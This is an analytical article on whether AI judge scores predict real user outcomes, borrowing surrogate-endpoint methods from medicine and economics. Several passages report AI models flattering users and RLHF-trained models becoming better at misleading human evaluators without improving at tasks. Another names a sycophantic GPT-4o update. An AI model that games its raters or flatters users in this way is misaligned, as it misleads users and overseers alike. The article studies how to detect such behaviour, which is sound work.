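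In one part of the research, participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. How bad this is depends on whether the participants should have apologised. The imagined disputes at least had a verdict from Reddit, though that is another human opinion.

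There was no verdict on who was at fault in the real disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the article's preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. They told one chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as justified, and the other to treat it as unjustified. Some participants who talked to the second chatbot may have become willing to apologise for something that wasn't their fault. Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from one chatbot's flattery and how much from the other's disapproval.

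The experiments measured intentions, not whether participants made up with their friends and relatives or whether those relationships were better a month later. The effect on willingness to make amends was much smaller for real disputes than for imagined ones, and the effect on behaviour could be even smaller.

The second experiment gives another reason to treat ratings and effects separately. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although AI had written all of the replies. People rated the reply's quality 0.64 points lower and trusted it less when they thought it came from AI, but the researchers found no sign that it influenced them less.

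## Why can a judge that correlates with outcomes still choose the worse system?

Researchers usually measure a judge's correlation with outcomes across individual answers, but developers use the judge to compare systems. Within any one system, the answers that score higher may well help people more. But a new system can score higher than the old one because of changes that raise its scores without helping users, even as it gets worse at what does help them.

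Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Trials that wait to see whether patients die or recover are slow and expensive, so medical researchers often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Some surrogates have badly misled doctors, and statisticians have worked out how.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that come too early, which are a risk factor for sudden death. In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) recall that the US Food and Drug Administration approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they acted against such irregular rhythms, although nobody had shown that the drugs kept people alive.

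The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that. It recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six early beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept the 1,727 whose early beats a drug suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. So a drug had already improved the surrogate in every patient in the comparison. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results after an average of ten months.

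| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of patients on placebo (interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so tracking them wouldn't have revealed the danger either.

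Doctors were right that patients with many early heartbeats were in more danger, but they wrongly assumed that a drug that removed those beats would also remove the danger.

(Some doctors then overcorrected. The 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they applied the result to heart conditions the trial had never studied. A surrogate that fails in one comparison may still work in others.)

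### Prentice's criterion

In the year of that preliminary report, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. Let $Z$ stand for the treatment a patient gets or, for a judge, the system that wrote the answer. Let $J$ be the quick measure, here the judge's score, and $Y$ the outcome. Then $J$ is a surrogate for $Y$ if a test of whether the treatments differ on $J$ is also a valid test of whether they differ on $Y$:

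$$f(J\mid Z)=f(J) \iff f(Y\mid Z)=f(Y),$$

where $f$ is a probability distribution. If two systems get the same scores, their users must do equally well, and if the scores differ, so must the outcomes.

Checking this directly would take a great many experiments, so Prentice added a working criterion. The score has to predict the outcome, and

$$f(Y\mid J,Z)=f(Y\mid J).$$

Among answers with the same score, users' outcomes must not depend on which system wrote the answer. For example, people who got a 7 out of 10 answer from system A should do just as well as people who got one from system B. If that holds at every score, and outcomes improve as scores rise, a system whose scores are higher throughout the range also has better average outcomes.

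Prentice stressed that the definition depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a judge might be a good surrogate for comparing tutors that differ in how well they know algebra but a bad one for tutors that differ in how friendly they sound. Calling a judge "validated" therefore makes little sense without saying for which comparisons.

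The criterion is hard to use in practice. A study can show that it fails by finding that system A's outputs scored 7 lead to worse results than system B's outputs with the same score. But a study that finds no such difference may have been too small to detect one. Buyse and colleagues credit this objection to Freedman. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

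### More polish, less substance

The invented example of substance and polish shows how a judge whose scores have a respectable correlation of 0.57 with the outcome can still fail the criterion. That judge copies the raters perfectly, so it rewards both qualities equally, although only substance helps the user.

Suppose the developer now tells the system to sound warmer and more certain. Average polish rises by 0.8. Average substance falls by 0.3, because the system drops caveats and skips checks. The expected changes are

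$$\text{rating: } 0.5(0.8)+0.5(-0.3)=+0.25, \qquad \text{outcome: } 0.8(-0.3)=-0.24.$$

If the judge compares one answer from each version, it prefers the new version about 60% of the time, but users of the new version do better only about 43% of the time. Collecting more answers makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. With a thousand answers from each version, the judge's preference is almost eight standard errors from zero.

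The usual validation study wouldn't detect any of this. The judge's correlation with the outcome is 0.57 both within the old version's answers and within the new version's, and it drops only to 0.53 if researchers mix the two sets in equal parts.

But Prentice's criterion fails. At any given score, the new version's answers lead to outcomes that are on average 0.44 worse than the old version's, because polish accounts for more of the new version's score. The same judge would have correctly favored the new model if it had 0.3 more substance and the same polish as the old one, which would have raised the rating by 0.15 and the outcome by 0.24.

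In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) looked for this kind of shift in real judge scores, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five versions of an AI system. They measured how a cheap judge's scores related to GPT-5's verdicts on one version, then checked whether the relation held on the others. It held for a near copy, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. For a version set up to be unhelpful, GPT-5's verdicts averaged 0.31 below what the scores predicted. That is a large gap, given that the paper's example of a system's value is 0.72.

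GPT-5's verdict is another opinion, so the study doesn't show how any of these scores relate to outcomes. A deliberately unhelpful system is also an extreme case, and the developer in the example needs to detect a much subtler one.

### How the paradox arises

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes, yet makes the outcomes worse. *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes three ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart in judging AI systems.

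The treatment may affect the outcome in ways that don't involve the surrogate. The heart drugs presumably did something harmful besides suppressing early beats, though the final analysis couldn't establish what. An AI system might write better answers but take so long that users finish later, and a judge that reads only the text would miss the delay.

Something else can also drive both the surrogate and the outcome. Easy questions tend to get good answers, and people with easy questions tend to succeed whatever answer they get. A judge could therefore correlate well with success just by telling easy questions from hard ones. I think this is the most underrated of the three for model judges, because the correlation is normally computed across many different questions in a validation set. Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem.

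Lastly, the treatment may improve the surrogate in people for whom the surrogate doesn't matter. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, and the quality of the answer doesn't affect how long the user takes on them. On the other 10%, each extra point of score saves the user ten minutes. If a new system gains a point on the easy questions and loses a point on the hard ones, its average score rises by 0.8, but its users take an average of one minute longer per question.

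### Treating each comparison of systems as one data point

A more direct way to find out whether a surrogate can choose between treatments is to look at many trials in which researchers measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Buyse and colleagues set out the standard method. In trial $i$, let $\alpha_i$ be the effect of the treatment on the surrogate and $\beta_i$ its effect on the outcome. For patient $j$,

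$$J_{ij} = \mu_{Ji} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Jij}, \qquad Y_{ij} = \mu_{Yi} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Yij}.$$

This gives two separate measures of validity. Individual-level validity is the squared correlation between the residuals $\varepsilon_J$ and $\varepsilon_Y$. It shows whether patients who do better on the surrogate than others in their trial and treatment group also have better outcomes. Trial-level validity, in its simplest form, is the squared correlation between $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ across trials. It shows whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome.

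For a judge, each "trial" is a comparison of two systems. $\alpha_i$ is the difference in their average scores and $\beta_i$ is the difference in their users' average outcomes. Here are five invented changes to a system, with the same weights for substance and polish as before.

| Change to the system | Polish | Substance | Judge's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
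| Warmer, more certain tone | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.25 | −0.24 |
| Extra checking step | 0 | +0.3 | +0.15 | +0.24 |
| Shorter answers | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.20 | +0.08 |
| Cheaper model | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

The last two columns correlate at 0.62, slightly above the judge's 0.57 on single answers. But a developer who followed the judge would make the wrong decision on two of the five changes, both mainly changes of style.

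Real surrogates vary a lot on these measures. Buyse and colleagues tested the time until the disease got worse as a surrogate for survival in four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. The squared correlation was 0.89 for individuals and about 0.94 for treatment effects, which they considered good enough. They also tested the change in a patient's eyesight after six months as a surrogate for the change after a year. Although this is the same measurement taken earlier, the squared correlations were only 0.48 and 0.69, and they judged it a poor surrogate.

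The two levels can also disagree. Simon, Ligtvoet and colleagues (2024), in *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, studied the time until this leukaemia progresses or the patient dies as a surrogate for overall survival. Among patients on newer targeted drugs, the two times were very closely related (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But across 21 comparisons of treatments, the correlation between the effects on progression and on survival was 0.75. By the German guidance that Simon and colleagues followed, 0.85 or more is strong evidence for a surrogate and 0.7 or less is weak, so they left the question open. (Among patients on older chemotherapy, the individual-level figure was only 0.52.)

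Agencies that decide which treatments to fund consider trial-level evidence the most important kind, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, but this evidence isn't conclusive. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, a simulation study of cancer screening, found that an invalid surrogate can have a significant trial-level correlation and that a valid one can have a correlation well below 1. According to the same study, even a good surrogate may save little time. Diagnosis at an advanced stage is a good surrogate for death from lung cancer because most advanced cases are fatal and most early ones aren't, but death often comes soon after the diagnosis.

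Buyse's eye data came from 36 clinics with between 2 and 18 patients each, which the analysis treated as separate trials. With so few patients, chance strongly influences both estimated effects, and it pushes them in the same direction because they come from the same people. The trial-level correlation therefore partly reflects the individual-level one. A developer who compares each pair of systems on 20 tasks, and measures both score and outcome on those tasks, will have the same problem.

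I know of no judge with a well-estimated correlation of this kind against measured outcomes. The closest example is Mozannar and colleagues' programming experiment, which recorded both helpfulness ratings and task times for seven models. But the ratings came from users, not a model judge, and seven models are far too few to estimate the correlation well. Medical researchers can draw on decades of trials that measured both a substitute measure and the real outcome. AI developers compare systems constantly, so they could build a similar collection quickly if they measured outcomes in even a small share of those comparisons.

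### What training does to the score

So far, added polish has been one of several changes to a system. Training against a judge makes such changes much more likely, because training reinforces whatever raises the judge's score.

A little searching usually helps. In the invented example, suppose the system writes four drafts and the user gets the one the judge scores highest. This raises the expected outcome by 0.58, compared with 0.82 for a judge that scored substance alone. Polish and substance are unrelated across ordinary drafts, so a draft with a high total score tends to be high in both. The developer can rely here on the judge's correlation with outcomes on single answers, because all the drafts come from the same system.

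Training changes the system itself. The warmer tone raises the score by 0.25 and the checking step raises it by 0.15, so a developer who can make only one of these changes and chooses by score will adopt the warmer tone. Real judges also make errors that ordinary drafts rarely trigger, and a more extensive search is more likely to find one. Sharma and colleagues found their most persuasive sycophantic answers this way, by keeping the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

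Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against each of the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

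When they optimised by picking the best of many drafts, the large model's score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the system's answers have moved from what it wrote originally (the square root of a standard distance between probability distributions), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is gone by $d=\alpha/\beta$. Larger reward models and more preference data postponed or softened the decline. But the standard was itself a model of human preferences, so the curve shows when training on a copy stops pleasing the original, and outcomes might start to suffer earlier.

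In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had real people judge models' answers to questions with known correct answers. The evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training on preferences), the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

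The problem in Wen's experiment is worse than in the example of substance and polish, where the raters' habits stay the same. Training the model also made the raters less accurate, so a developer who checked the trained model with fresh ratings would have been reassured. The models were small and are now obsolete. The evaluators were short of time, but so are most people who rate an AI system's answers.

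Later work found the same pattern in newer systems. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. In 2026, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz's tutoring metric, which did not use a language model for scoring, rose while educators' ratings of the lesson plans fell.

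### The right order and the wrong size

A judge can also choose the better system but greatly exaggerate its advantage. Many validation studies report rank correlations, which don't measure this error because they depend only on the order of the scores.

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) gives an example. A decompiler turns a finished program back into readable code, but names such as "count" come back as "iVar1" and the original comments are lost. Asjad had Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite such code with descriptive names and new comments. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the raw and rewritten versions from 1 to 5, and a volunteer who didn't know the hypotheses rated 20 of the same pairs.

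| Quality rated | Volunteer: raw, rewritten | Judge: raw, rewritten | Judge's gap as a multiple of the volunteer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear names | 2.05, 4.60 | 1.10, 4.65 | 1.4 |
| Clear structure | 3.65, 4.25 | 3.15, 4.50 | 2.3 |
| Useful comments | 1.45, 4.90 | 1.00, 4.85 | 1.1 |
| Overall usefulness | 3.00, 4.25 | 1.30, 4.75 | 2.8 |

On overall usefulness, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the volunteer's, and both nearly always preferred the rewritten version. But the improvement was 3.45 points in the judge's ratings and 1.25 in the volunteer's. They disagreed mostly about the raw code. The volunteer thought it had poor names and almost no useful comments but still found it moderately useful, perhaps because its structure was fairly clear. The judge's overall rating was close to its ratings for names and comments.

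Ratings from one volunteer with no experience of this kind of work can't show whether the judge or the volunteer was right. When the volunteer rated four of the pairs again, only a quarter of the ratings matched the first ones. Asjad treats the result as a measured disagreement and says neither the judge nor the volunteer is a validated instrument.

Other measurements in the study suggest that the judge's ratings are weak evidence of substance. Raw code passed its tests in 77 of 125 cases and rewritten code in 75, so rewriting made no clear difference to whether the code worked. The judge also rated rewritten code just as highly for newly written functions as for textbook ones, although rewriting moved the names in the newly written functions only about half as far towards the originals (a difference that could be due to chance). Asjad didn't measure whether rewriting helped anyone understand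 a program sooner, which is the outcome that matters to someone reading decompiled code.

The size of an improvement matters when the improvement costs money. A firm willing to pay for rewriting if it added two points of usefulness would buy it based on the judge's ratings but decline based on the volunteer's. If judges always overstated differences by the same factor, the firm could divide by it, but in this one small study the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.8 depending on the question. GPT-4.1's estimates in the Nairobi clinics were also uneven, well above the physicians' for treatment errors but equal to theirs for test-ordering errors.

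## How can a judge be checked and corrected with a few measured outcomes?

A few hundred measured outcomes can show whether a judge's scores are related to results, and can be used to convert those scores into rough predictions. They can also show when the predictions are badly wrong for a new system, but they usually can't show which of two similar systems helps people more.

Developers should first test whether the judge's scores are related to the measured outcomes at all, because no correction can make unrelated scores predictive.

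### Sixty sales conversations

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this test at a large Chinese matchmaking platform, where consultants chat with parents who register on behalf of their adult children and try to sell them subscriptions. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored conversations from 1 to 5 on each of seven qualities. The researchers then used the platform's records to see which parents had paid.

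Their main sample had 60 conversations with human consultants, of which 25 led to a sale.

| What the judge scored | Correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing (when to press on and when to pause) | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering earlier messages | 0.02 |
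| Overall score | 0.27 |

The overall score did worse than its two best parts because it also counted qualities that had little to do with sales. When Chen and colleagues gave pacing 40% of the weight and memory none, the correlation rose to 0.35. That figure overstates how well the new weights work, because the researchers chose the weights already knowing which qualities mattered. When they instead chose weights using three quarters of the conversations and tested them on the rest, the correlation averaged 0.29, compared with 0.18 for equal weights. It varied greatly from one test group to the next.

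Sixty conversations leave a lot of uncertainty about the 0.27 as well. The usual way to get an interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ cases is to convert it to

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. Here $z$ is 0.28 and its standard error is 0.13. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.49.

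At the lower end of its interval, the overall score would be almost useless for predicting sales, while at the upper end it would account for about a quarter of the variation in sales. The interval for pacing runs from 0.11 to 0.56, so we can't conclude from this study that pacing predicts sales better than the overall score does. Narrowing the overall score's interval to 0.1 either way would take about 330 conversations.

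The correlation of 0.27 also depends on the sample, in which the researchers deliberately included many conversations that ended in a sale. Across the whole platform, only 319 of 59,316 conversations (about 0.5%) did. If the scores of conversations with and without a sale differ by the same amount there, the correlation is only about 0.04, because nearly every high-scoring conversation still ends without a sale.

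In an earlier pilot of 14 conversations, which mixed human consultants with an AI one, conversations without a sale scored higher on the rubric (2.70 on average) than those with a sale (2.48). This gap mostly reflects differences between the two kinds of consultant and how their conversations were chosen. All three sales came from humans, whose conversations the researchers had picked from completed transactions. None of the ten AI conversations led to a sale, but the AI got high marks for memory, which raised its overall score. The main sample removed this problem by leaving out the AI, so it doesn't show whether the rubric predicts an AI system's sales.

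Even in the main sample, the scores may not measure what the consultant contributed. A parent who has already decided to buy makes any consultant look well paced, and Chen and colleagues couldn't control for that. The judge may also have read the part of the conversation where the parent agreed to pay. And a sale reflects the platform's interests more than the parent's. In half of a set of successful conversations, parents later lost trust in the service, and 43% mentioned a refund.

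### Tests that prove less than they seem to

A judge can predict most outcomes correctly and still be useless. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) examines commercial judges that predict which of two web page designs will win an A/B test, a randomised trial on live users. In curated collections of such tests the new design usually wins, so a judge that always picks the new design is right about 75% to 85% of the time. A useful judge has to be right more often than that. The paper's own best method had an inconclusive result on previously unseen tests.

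A successful trial of a product doesn't validate the judge behind it either. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service that used a judge to maintain the quality of its recommendation explanations. In a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, the service compared showing these explanations with showing none. Sessions in which members found something to watch rose by 0.3%. The explanations seem to have helped a little, but nobody tested whether explanations with higher scores helped more. To test that, the service would have had to show lower-scoring explanations to some randomly chosen members.

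### The surrogate index

If scores and outcomes are related, the next step is to convert the scores into expected outcomes. Economists have a similar problem when they test a policy whose effects take years to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines a new experiment with an older dataset. The experiment records who got the treatment and some early results, but not the final outcome. The older dataset has both the early results and the final outcome, though it doesn't show who got the treatment.

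The researcher first uses the older dataset to predict the outcome $Y$ from the early results $S$ and people's background characteristics $X$:

$$\mu(s,x)=E[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x].$$

This prediction is the surrogate index. The researcher then calculates it for everyone in the experiment and compares the treated group's average with the control group's.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing high school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 point higher chance. The predicted effect of smaller classes on the chance of finishing is then $4\times0.5+2\times1=4$ percentage points. For a model judge, the early results would be its scores on several criteria, such as empathy and pacing, and the treatment would be the choice of AI system. We would estimate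 the weight of each criterion from past outcomes instead of guessing it.

The method needs three assumptions.

- **Unconfoundedness:** the treated and control groups are comparable, as they are in a randomised trial, or the researcher can adjust for the differences.
- **Surrogacy:** the treatment affects the outcome only through the early results. This is Prentice's working criterion again.
- **Comparability:** the same early results lead to the same average outcome in the old data and the new.

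Athey and colleagues point out that these two datasets can't test surrogacy, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome. They tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of results from four places. They hid Riverside's long-term results and, for the other three places, who had received training. Using an index built from the first six quarters, they estimated the long-term effect on employment in Riverside. Their estimate was close to the one from the actual long-term results, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

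*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success with revenue. After the first month, estimates from its index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

Both cases are more favourable than the case of a judge. Having a job in the first year is an early instance of the outcome, while a judge's score is an opinion about a text.

### Correcting a judge with the system's own outcomes

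Prediction-powered inference doesn't need surrogacy or comparability, but the developer has to measure some outcomes for the very system under evaluation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest version, for a judge that passes or fails each output:

$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of outputs the judge passes in a large sample. The developer also follows up $m$ other cases. For case $j$, $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict and $Y_j$ is the actual outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The sum measures how much the judge overstates success in these cases, and the formula subtracts it.

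Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. The developer follows up with 100 more users, chosen at random. The judge passes 82 of their answers, but only 70 of these users succeed. The judge's pass rate is 12 points too high, so the corrected success rate is 68%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge adds little precision. Suppose the judge was wrong about 20 of the 100 users, passing 16 who failed and failing 4 who succeeded. The corrected estimate would have a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Ignoring the judge and counting only the 70 successes among those 100 users would give a standard error of 4.6 points, so the judge's ten thousand scores barely improve the estimate's precision.

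A refined version multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight, chosen to make the error as small as possible. When scores are far more plentiful than outcomes, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,(1-\rho^2)}{m},$$

where $\rho$ is the judge's correlation with the outcome. With a correlation of 0.27, 100 measured outcomes are as informative as 108 without a judge. With 0.57, the figure for the perfect copy of raters in the substance-and-polish example, they are worth 148, and with 0.80 they are worth 278. Criterion validity therefore determines how much follow-up work a judge can save.

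*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied the refined version to product search at Amazon, to estimate what share of the top four results were relevant. Adding 60,000 model-judged searches to 30 that people had labelled cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as having people label 48 searches instead of 30. Adding only 3,000 judged searches worked almost as well.

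Divekar then used 100 human labels to correct the judge and rank three versions of a working search system that the uncorrected judge couldn't tell apart. An A/B test confirmed the ranking, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. The labels were experts' opinions of relevance, so they corrected the judge towards those opinions. Only the A/B test measured sales. Three versions can be ranked in only six ways, so one correct ranking is encouraging but could be luck.

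### Causal Judge Evaluation

A developer who tries dozens of systems may not be able to follow up with enough users for each one. Landesberg and Narayan designed Causal Judge Evaluation for this situation. It uses the same conversion from judge scores to outcomes for many systems, and checks with a small sample whether the conversion still holds for each. The method works as follows when the developer can generate new answers from every system.

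1. A cheap judge scores every system's answers to the same prompts.
2. The developer measures outcomes for a small random share of one system's answers.
3. The method fits a curve that gives the average outcome at each score and never falls as the score rises (isotonic regression). If answers scoring 6 succeed 50% of the time and an equal number scoring 7 succeed 46% of the time, the curve gives both 48%. The method can also take an answer's length into account, so that the judge's taste for long answers doesn't distort the result.
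4. The average of a system's converted scores, with a correction much like the one in prediction-powered inference, is the estimate for that system.
5. To find the margin of error, the method resamples the prompts at random, refits the curve and recalculates the estimate, 2,000 times over. The interval therefore includes uncertainty about the curve itself.
6. For each new system, the developer measures 50 to 200 outcomes and calculates the residuals, which are the outcomes minus the curve's predictions. If their average is clearly different from zero, the developer fits a new curve for that system or doesn't report a value.

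Converting a judge's scores with a curve that only rises can't correct how the judge ranks individual answers. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 ways of converting judges' scores to match human ratings, and the median rank correlation with the ratings was 0.494 both before and after conversion.

The curve can still change how systems rank, because it changes their averages. Suppose answers scoring 2, 5 and 9 succeed 10%, 60% and 70% of the time. A system whose answers all score 5 has an average score of 5 and succeeds 60% of the time. A system whose answers score 2 half the time and 9 the other half has a higher average score, 5.5, but succeeds only 40% of the time.

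Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on the 4,961 prompts and five systems described earlier, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge. When they used all the prompts and labelled 5% of cases, the method put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order. Across all the sample sizes and labelling rates they tried, it averaged 94%, compared with 91% for the raw scores.

Four of the ten possible pairs included the deliberately unhelpful system, which is easy to rank last. If both methods always ranked it last, their average accuracies on the other six pairs were about 91% and 85%.

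Calibration made a much bigger difference to the estimates of how good each system was, cutting the typical error by 72%. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw scores contained the right value in none of 50 repeated runs, because the judge's scores were on the wrong scale. Collecting more scores only narrowed the interval around the wrong number. With calibration and resampling, the intervals contained the right value about 95% of the time.

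The coverage figures leave out the unhelpful system, which failed the residual test because of the gap described earlier. It still came last by a wide margin, so the failure didn't change the ranking, but the method correctly reported no value for it.

However, the "outcome" was only GPT-5's rating, and GPT-5 and the cheap judge had the same prompt, which asked for a rating from 0 to 100 based on relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness. If both models overrate confident answers, that shared bias counts as accuracy. Landesberg and Narayan expect real users of the method to replace GPT-5's ratings with human ratings or business results, but only business results would make it a test against outcomes.

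They also ran a smaller test on programming problems, where the outcome was whether the code passed its tests. With 97 labelled cases, calibration reduced the error by 32%. But this figure covers only the two systems that passed the residual test, and both had pass rates within 0.2 percentage points of the system used to fit the curve. The test therefore doesn't show whether the curve can measure larger differences between systems.

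The residual test was more informative. It flagged a system that wrote deliberately buggy code and another in which GPT-4o-mini judged its own code. The predictions for the second system were 6.5 points too high, perhaps because the model missed the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

### Scores or comparisons?

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalyses a public sample of Landesberg and Narayan's data and recommends using judges only to compare answers. Among 480 answers from one system, the cheap judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with GPT-5's, and 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85. But when Sood paired the answers and left out ties, the judge and GPT-5 picked the same winner in 73.6% of pairs.

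The second figure sounds much better than the first, but it contains little new information. If a tie counts as half right, the judge's success rate falls to 64%. For scores that follow a bell curve, a correlation of $r$ implies a success rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin r,$$

which is 63% when $r$ is 0.39.

Sood also compared different systems' answers to the same prompt, which is closer to what a developer needs. The judge gave both answers the same score in 23 of the 49 pairs and agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of the other 26, or 84.6%. But 18 of those 22 agreements involved the unhelpful system. On the remaining eight of the 26 pairs, the judge agreed with GPT-5 four times, which is no better than chance.

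The main argument for comparisons is that they don't require the judge to have a stable scale. A developer choosing between two systems needs to know how often one beats the other. Sood proposes calibrating comparisons too, by converting the gap between two scores into the probability that the first answer is really better. A judge that rewards polish would still favour the more polished answer, so the developer would have to check this conversion for each new pair of systems as well.

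### A lead that disappears

An invented example shows how calibration and the residual test work together. A judge gives each answer a low, middle or high score. The developer has followed up many users of system A and found success rates of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 for the three scores. A new system, B, gets far more high scores than A, and the developer follows up 100 of its users.

| Judge's score | Success rate with A | Share of A's answers | Share of B's answers | B's users followed up | B's users who succeeded |
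|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 30% | 10% | 10 | 3 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 40% | 30% | 30 | 15 |
| High | 0.70 | 30% | 60% | 60 | 30 |

Before the follow-up, the calibration predicts

$$\text{A: } 0.3(0.30)+0.4(0.50)+0.3(0.70)=0.50,$$
$$\text{B: } 0.1(0.30)+0.3(0.50)+0.6(0.70)=0.60.$$

Only 48 of B's 100 users succeeded, although the calibration predicted 60. If the calibration held for B, a result this low would happen only about 1% of the time. So the calibration fails for B, and B's apparent 10-point lead disappears.

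The table also shows that it fails for B's high scores, which go with a success rate of 0.50 instead of the 0.70 seen for A. B's low and middle scores go with the same success rates as A's. B may have learned to write in a way that the judge scores highly. The developer should now use B's own results, which put its success rate at 0.48, with an interval of about 0.38 to 0.58. These results don't show that B is worse than A, and it could still be several points better.

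The developer could also have missed the problem. With 100 cases, a residual test has only about a 72% chance of detecting a 12-point error and will usually miss a 5-point error. Passing the test therefore doesn't mean that the calibration is accurate enough to compare two systems a few points apart.

The test also checks only the average error. If B's low scores had corresponded to better outcomes than A's low scores, and its high scores to worse ones, the errors could have cancelled out. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing high and low scores separately when this matters, but that takes more cases.

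### Following up real users

Calibrating a judge on ordinary records is risky even when outcomes are plentiful, because the records may be confounded. For example, easy questions can raise both scores and success rates. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that, with such confounding, a surrogate index overstates the effect of a change.

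Online platforms have a lot of experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from companies such as Netflix, Meta and Pinterest. It describes a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. The experts generally preferred to learn from past experiments, but few platforms have run enough long ones.

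The participants were less worried about early results pointing in the wrong direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This supports using early measurements of the outcome itself, which the participants found hard to improve on. It is much weaker evidence for relying on a judge's opinion. If a developer wants to know whether users will still be finishing their work faster after six months, users' speed in the first week may well be a better guide than any judge's score.

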